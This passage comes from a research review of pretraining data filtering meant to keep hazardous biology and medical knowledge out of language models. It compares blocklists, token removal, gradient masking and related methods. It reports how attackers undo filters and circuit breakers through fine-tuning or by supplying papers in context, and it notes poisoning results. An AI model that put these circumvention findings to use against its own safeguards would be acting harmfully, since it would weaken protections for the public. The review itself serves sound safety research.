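O'Brien and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens in all, including the final mixture. They then asked each model the WMDP biology questions in two ways, as a multiple-choice test and as a cloze test, which scores each answer separately. These are the scores of the unfiltered model and of the model filtered with the blocklist alone:

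| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 25% |
| Cloze | 36.34% | 24.44% | 25% |

Filtering lowered the model's score on the cloze test to the level of guessing. Its margin above guessing on the multiple-choice test fell from 18.0 points to 10.4, leaving 58% of the original margin.

Guessing from the answer choices probably explains some of the difference. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original benchmark. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other language models had all answered correctly from the answer choices alone, which left 868 for the multiple-choice scores above. The filtered model still scored 49% on the dropped questions. Questions that only one or two of the three models could guess stayed in the test, so some of the remaining 10.4 points may also come from guessing. The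 rest may come from knowledge the model learned from missed documents or from ordinary biology.

The filter might also have lowered scores by removing text that teaches models how to take exams. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents screened with the blocklist. Both gained about two points, so the gap between them stayed the same.

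A model can also score badly on knowledge it still has. Circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training, scrambles a model's internal activity when it handles a forbidden subject. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on harmless Wikipedia text, the safeguard quickly stopped working, so the model must still have had the knowledge. The same fine-tuning didn't change the filtered models' scores, and they also resisted training on 305 million tokens of text on the target subject. Together, these results are good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge.

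The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it. To test this, the researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of papers in the forget set. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts but trivial for anyone with the summary. Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using the summaries, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the summary.

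Filtering therefore removes facts but leaves the model able to read and apply a biology paper. A model with a search tool can look up facts that are easy to find online, so catching every copy of them matters less. Filtering is most useful for knowledge that is hard to find, but missing a single document could also matter most there.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for scientific facts because they are precise and appear in only a small part of the corpus. A model can learn to be rude without seeing any particular document, and when other teams filtered out toxic language, their models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour.

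### Removing tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford studied how the effect of filtering changes with model size, which required training many models. They couldn't afford to train any large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove knowledge of medicine, which even fairly small models can learn, while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

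Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents, because a word like "virus" may refer to medicine or computing. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They identified 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They also labelled neighbouring tokens with weaker activations, so that the labels covered whole phrases. They then trained a small classifier on these labels, because running the autoencoder over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute.

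They compared three kinds of filtering:

- **Document filtering** removes every document that the classifier flags.
- **Loss masking** leaves medical tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them.
- **Token removal** also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

To compare the results, they calculated a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

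For the largest models, the slowdown was over 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering.

These slowdowns can be converted to model sizes. Rathi and Radford increased the training data in proportion to model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the size. A slowdown of 30 therefore means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters, which is smaller than any in the comparison, so the figure seems to be an extrapolation and may be quite inaccurate. It is still so far above 30 that token removal was almost certainly the stronger filter.

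Other tests support the same conclusion. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, with little or no loss in other subjects. The token-filtered models mostly answered everyday health questions with nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria". Document filtering did less damage to these answers.

Comparing token filtering with document filtering suggests how much a model can learn from scattered sentences. Even a perfect document filter leaves medical sentences in pages that are mainly about something else. The document classifier made a much weaker filter than the token classifier, despite its higher F1 score (0.941 versus 0.894). The scores aren't directly comparable because one counts documents and the other counts tokens. The document score also doesn't measure what a model learns from the leftover sentences.

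Removing medical tokens from the training data didn't stop models from recognising medical questions well enough to refuse them. After the same refusal training, these models refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered models often refused both health questions and ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford think token filtering lets a model distinguish text it has learned from text it hasn't. That would be enough for refusing a whole subject, but not for separating one part of medicine from another.

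### What labelling errors cost

Rathi and Radford also flipped a random share of their best classifier's labels, so training included some medical tokens and excluded some harmless ones. They then trained models with up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data.

The classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. Flipping a correct label adds an error, but flipping a wrong one corrects it, so for a classifier with accuracy a and a flip rate r:

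error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

If a is 89%, flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%, and flipping 10% raises it to about 19%.

The slowdown followed a power law, so small increases in error made the filter much less effective when errors were rare, but mattered less once the labels were already poor. If the curve continues below 11% error, slightly improving a good classifier would help more than slightly improving a bad one. The experiment couldn't test this because 11% was the lowest error rate available.

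Rathi and Radford argue that a developer can compensate for a poor classifier by setting its threshold for very high recall. The filter then removes nearly all the medical text and much of everything else, but a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what remains. In their tests, as models grew, removing more tokens brought them closer to the ideal of knowing little medicine and much else. It also made them worse at every subject, so a developer would need spare data and computing power.

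This test varied the threshold of the paper's best classifier and did not include a poor one. It shows that aggressive filtering can be worthwhile at scale, but the claim about poor classifiers is partly an inference. Lowering the threshold also recovers only text that the classifier scored somewhat high. If a hazardous page scores the same as a recipe, no usable threshold will catch it.

### Confining what missed text teaches

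Another approach accepts that the filter will miss some text and tries to control where in the model the missed text is learned. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small part of the network for the dangerous subject and delete that part after training. Their method, selective gradient masking, works like this:

1. Before training, the developer reserves a few of the model's parameters in every layer. The rest are for general use.
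2. When the model trains on text labelled as dangerous, the whole network makes the prediction, but training changes only the reserved parameters.
3. When it trains on text that is confidently labelled harmless, the reserved parameters are off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
4. When it trains on unlabelled text, every parameter is on and training can change them all.
5. At the end, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

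Dangerous text that the labels miss falls under step 4, so it could teach any part of the network, but most of what it teaches seems to go to the reserved part. Once the model has trained on enough labelled examples, the reserved parameters already contribute heavily to predicting such text, so a new example mostly changes them. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring how strongly each text pushed each group of parameters to change. Unlabelled text on the target subject mainly affected the reserved ones.

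Their main test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They varied the share of Spanish stories that the labels missed, which is one minus the recall. With ordinary filtering, the model's Spanish improved quickly once the filter missed even a few stories, while with masking it improved much more slowly. When the labels missed 1%, masking removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter, though the model's English only roughly matched that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

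The researchers also measured how much the missed stories taught the part of the model that remained after deletion:

leakage = tokens that would teach an ordinary model the same amount / tokens that the labels missed

In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was not labeled as Spanish. The finished model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on the same English text plus 965,000 tokens of Spanish. Leakage, the ratio of those two token counts, was therefore about 0.7%, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. With ordinary filtering, leakage is always 100%, because nothing prevents the whole model from learning from the missed text.

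A second experiment was closer to real filtering. Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They used Wikipedia's own topic labels and added no artificial errors. One filter removed only biology articles, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally well on each kind of text. A negative number means that the model did better than the unfiltered one:

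| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology while keeping more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, probably because medical and chemical articles contain some biology, which the model stored mostly in the reserved parameters. The filtered models did better on other subjects because they were trained on more text about everything else in place of the biology.

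The models were very small, as Shilov and colleagues point out, and the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text. Biology also made up nearly 4% of the training tokens, which is probably far more than a truly dangerous subject would.

### Two later variants

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea with GRAM, a method that adds a separate small module for each sensitive subject. A developer can then train one model and switch subjects on for approved users. In one test with 800-million-parameter models, they hid the labels of half the training data. Ordinary filtering treated all the unlabelled text as harmless, so its recall was about 50%.

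The filtered model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through training, so removing half of the relevant text had set it back by only about 15% of a training run. GRAM did much better, but the model still kept a good deal of ability, matching an unfiltered model 60% of the way through training.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most medical fifth of a corpus and used some of the removed documents to train the model against the subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed documents, to make the model worse at predicting them. The model also became worse at predicting medical text that they hadn't used in these reversed steps.

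After filtering and suppression, an attacker had to train a model of about a billion parameters on 2.09 million tokens of medical papers before it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model. After filtering alone, 0.10 million tokens were enough. Glarou and Jaggi stress that both amounts are small. They also note that documents the classifier misses stay in the ordinary training data, so suppression can counteract them only if its effect spreads beyond the documents it uses.

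The 0.10 million tokens are hard to square with the resistance that other teams found:

| Experiment | Size of model | Subject | Fine-tuning needed to undo the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Proxy for weapons biology | More than 305 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million parameters | Biology on Wikipedia | 85 to 92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion parameters | Medicine | 0.10 million tokens |

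O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions about particular facts, whereas the other two teams tested only whether it could predict text on the subject. A model trained on web pages may get much better at predicting medical papers just by learning how such papers are written. Glarou and Jaggi also gave their attacker the training settings that worked fastest against each model. Resistance to fine-tuning depends on what the attacker is trying to recover, so one experiment's result is weak evidence of how long a filter would withstand fine-tuning in general.

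### Do larger models make filtering stronger?

In several of these tests, filtering became more effective as models grew. The slowdowns that Rathi and Radford measured increased with model size for both document and token filtering. Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the larger the models were, the further the filtered ones fell behind the unfiltered ones on the removed subjects. They suggest that small models mostly learn how language works in general, which they can learn from any text, while larger models also learn the subject itself, which they can't do without the right documents.

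As models get larger, a filtered model can fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart and still learn more dangerous facts. Suppose a small model learns 20 of 100 such facts without filtering and 10 with it, while a large model learns 90 without filtering and 20 with it. The gap grows from 10 facts to 70, but the large filtered model learns twice as many facts as the small filtered one.

The same applies to a slowdown. If C is the compute used in training and s is the slowdown, then for the filtered subject the model has in effect trained with:

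effective compute = C / s

If C grows a thousandfold while s grows from 10 to 100, effective compute still grows a hundredfold. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger filtered models predicted medical text better than smaller ones, though they improved more slowly than unfiltered models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues likewise say in a blog post about GRAM that their bigger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms.

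Comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one helps a developer tell whether the filter works. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know what it can do, and filtered models can become more capable of hazardous tasks even while the filter's relative effect grows.

The results on how model size affects fine-tuning are also mixed. Roland and colleagues gave every model the same half a million tokens on each removed subject, and larger models recovered less of the gap. But in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the text needed to undo filtering fell slightly, from 0.13 million tokens to 0.10 million, as models grew from 113 million parameters to about a billion. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining.

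Roland and colleagues also assumed in their scaling experiments that every document was labeled correctly. Their results therefore apply to a filter that misses nothing, and don't show whether missed documents matter more or less as models grow. Rathi and Radford's results are more relevant because their classifier made real mistakes, but their largest model was tiny by current standards.

Missed documents are a concern mainly because larger models can learn from fewer examples. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility of "U-shaped" scaling, in which filtering becomes more effective as models grow to a certain size, then less effective once they can learn a dangerous ability from the few documents the filter misses. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. Shilov and colleagues share this concern and cite data poisoning research in which the number of malicious documents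 needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. Those documents, however, were crafted to influence the model, unlike the pages a filter misses.

More direct evidence comes from *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), which describes models trained on a mixture of web text and short biographies. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each one hundreds of times. Above that share, it started to learn them. With the share held fixed, models below a critical size also memorised almost none of the biographies, while larger models learned them.

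If hazardous text behaves in the same way, a filter doesn't have to find everything. It only has to bring the share of hazardous text below the critical level. With a prevalence of π and a critical share of c, the recall must satisfy:

R > 1 − c/π

Suppose one token in 10,000 is hazardous and a model learns nothing from hazardous text if its share is below one in 100,000. A filter then needs a recall just above 90%. If a larger model can learn from a share of one in a million, the same corpus requires a recall above 99%. These numbers are invented, and the biographies are a simplified stand-in for real knowledge, but they show how both sides of the dispute could be right. The same filter could prevent a small model from learning the hazardous knowledge but fail to prevent a large one, even while the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened.

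Larger models also usually train on more text. If recall and prevalence stay the same, a corpus ten times larger contains ten times as many missed documents.

### Random errors and blind spots

Rathi and Radford deliberately made labels worse by flipping those of random tokens, and Shilov and colleagues did so by hiding those of randomly chosen Spanish stories. But a real filter's mistakes are systematic. For example, a blocklist made from scientific papers may miss pages in everyday language, and an English classifier may miss all text in other languages.

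Two filters with the same recall can therefore leave very different material behind. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 hazardous documents, 100 on each of ten procedures, and two filters each find 900 of them. One misses documents at random and leaves about ten on each procedure. The other finds everything on nine procedures and nothing on the tenth. What a model learns depends on how many documents it needs:

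| Documents needed to learn a procedure | Procedures learned after random misses | Procedures learned after missing one procedure entirely |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 |
| 50 | 0 | 1 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

If the model needs 50 documents to learn a procedure, only the blind spot does harm, so experiments with random errors would make filtering look safer than it is. If the model needs only five, random misses are the bigger problem because they leave enough documents to learn all ten procedures. Random misses could therefore become more dangerous as models learn from fewer examples. Still, an attacker may want only one complete procedure, and the blind spot lets the model learn it in two of the three cases.

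Randomly flipped tokens also leave single medical words scattered among placeholders or masked text, while a missed page leaves a whole coherent passage. A model can probably learn more from 100 consecutive tokens about a treatment than from 100 tokens taken from 100 different pages.

Blind spots could also weaken gradient masking, which relies on missed text being similar enough to the labelled examples to change the reserved parameters. The missed Spanish stories were easily similar enough, because they shared a language and much of their vocabulary with the labelled ones. A page that explains a dangerous procedure in unfamiliar terms might change the rest of the network instead.

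In the Wikipedia experiment, the missed biology was whatever appeared in articles filed under other topics, not a random sample. Masking still removed more of it than either filter did, which gives some reason for optimism. But articles on medicine and biology share many words, so this was a fairly mild blind spot. Roland and colleagues list label errors that "aren't random" among the subjects that need more research.

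Glarou and Jaggi used one classifier both to choose the training text and to sort web pages into medical and general test sets, and they warn that the filter and the tests may share blind spots. They therefore also tested their models on medical papers and exam questions from other sources. A developer working on a truly dangerous subject would find it harder to get an independent test, because few people can write one and publishing it would be unsafe. As with the synthetic documents that misled Chen and colleagues, a model could do badly on the developer's questions and still have learned material from pages the developer hadn't thought to look for.

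### Common proxies and rare knowledge

All the subjects these teams removed are far more common than instructions for building a weapon are likely to be. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens in the Wikipedia experiment, and each of the four sensitive subjects that Roland and colleagues used with their 800-million-parameter models made up about 0.25%. By the earlier estimate, about 1% of the documents in the corpus that O'Brien and colleagues filtered were on their target subject.

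If a filter finds 99% of the documents on a subject that makes up 1% of a corpus, it misses one document in every 10,000 in the corpus. That is 100 times the share of hazardous documents in the example corpus, where one document in a million is hazardous before filtering. A model trained after such filtering therefore sees much more of the filtered subject than a model trained on unfiltered data might see of a rare one.

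For rare knowledge, this could make the published results too pessimistic. A model may never learn something that appears only a few times in its training data, and if the biography experiments are a good guide, it may learn nothing from a subject below the critical share. Some dangerous knowledge might be too rare to need filtering, but developers can't count on this because they often give scientific text extra weight late in training. Scientific papers and encyclopedia articles made up about 30% of the final mixture that O'Brien and colleagues used, so a rare paper could make up a much larger share of that mixture than of the web.

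The results could also be too optimistic. Medical ability depends on millions of separate facts, so a model that learns a few of them from missed pages still knows little about medicine. Building a weapon may depend on only a handful of steps, some of which might appear in just one or two documents. Even if only 1% of the relevant documents are missed, they could teach the model the one step that an attacker lacks.

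An average score wouldn't show that a filtered model had learned one crucial fact from a missed document. That fact would raise the model's accuracy on the 868 multiple-choice questions by at most about 0.12 percentage points. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, simply training models on more multiple-choice questions raised their scores by about two percentage points.
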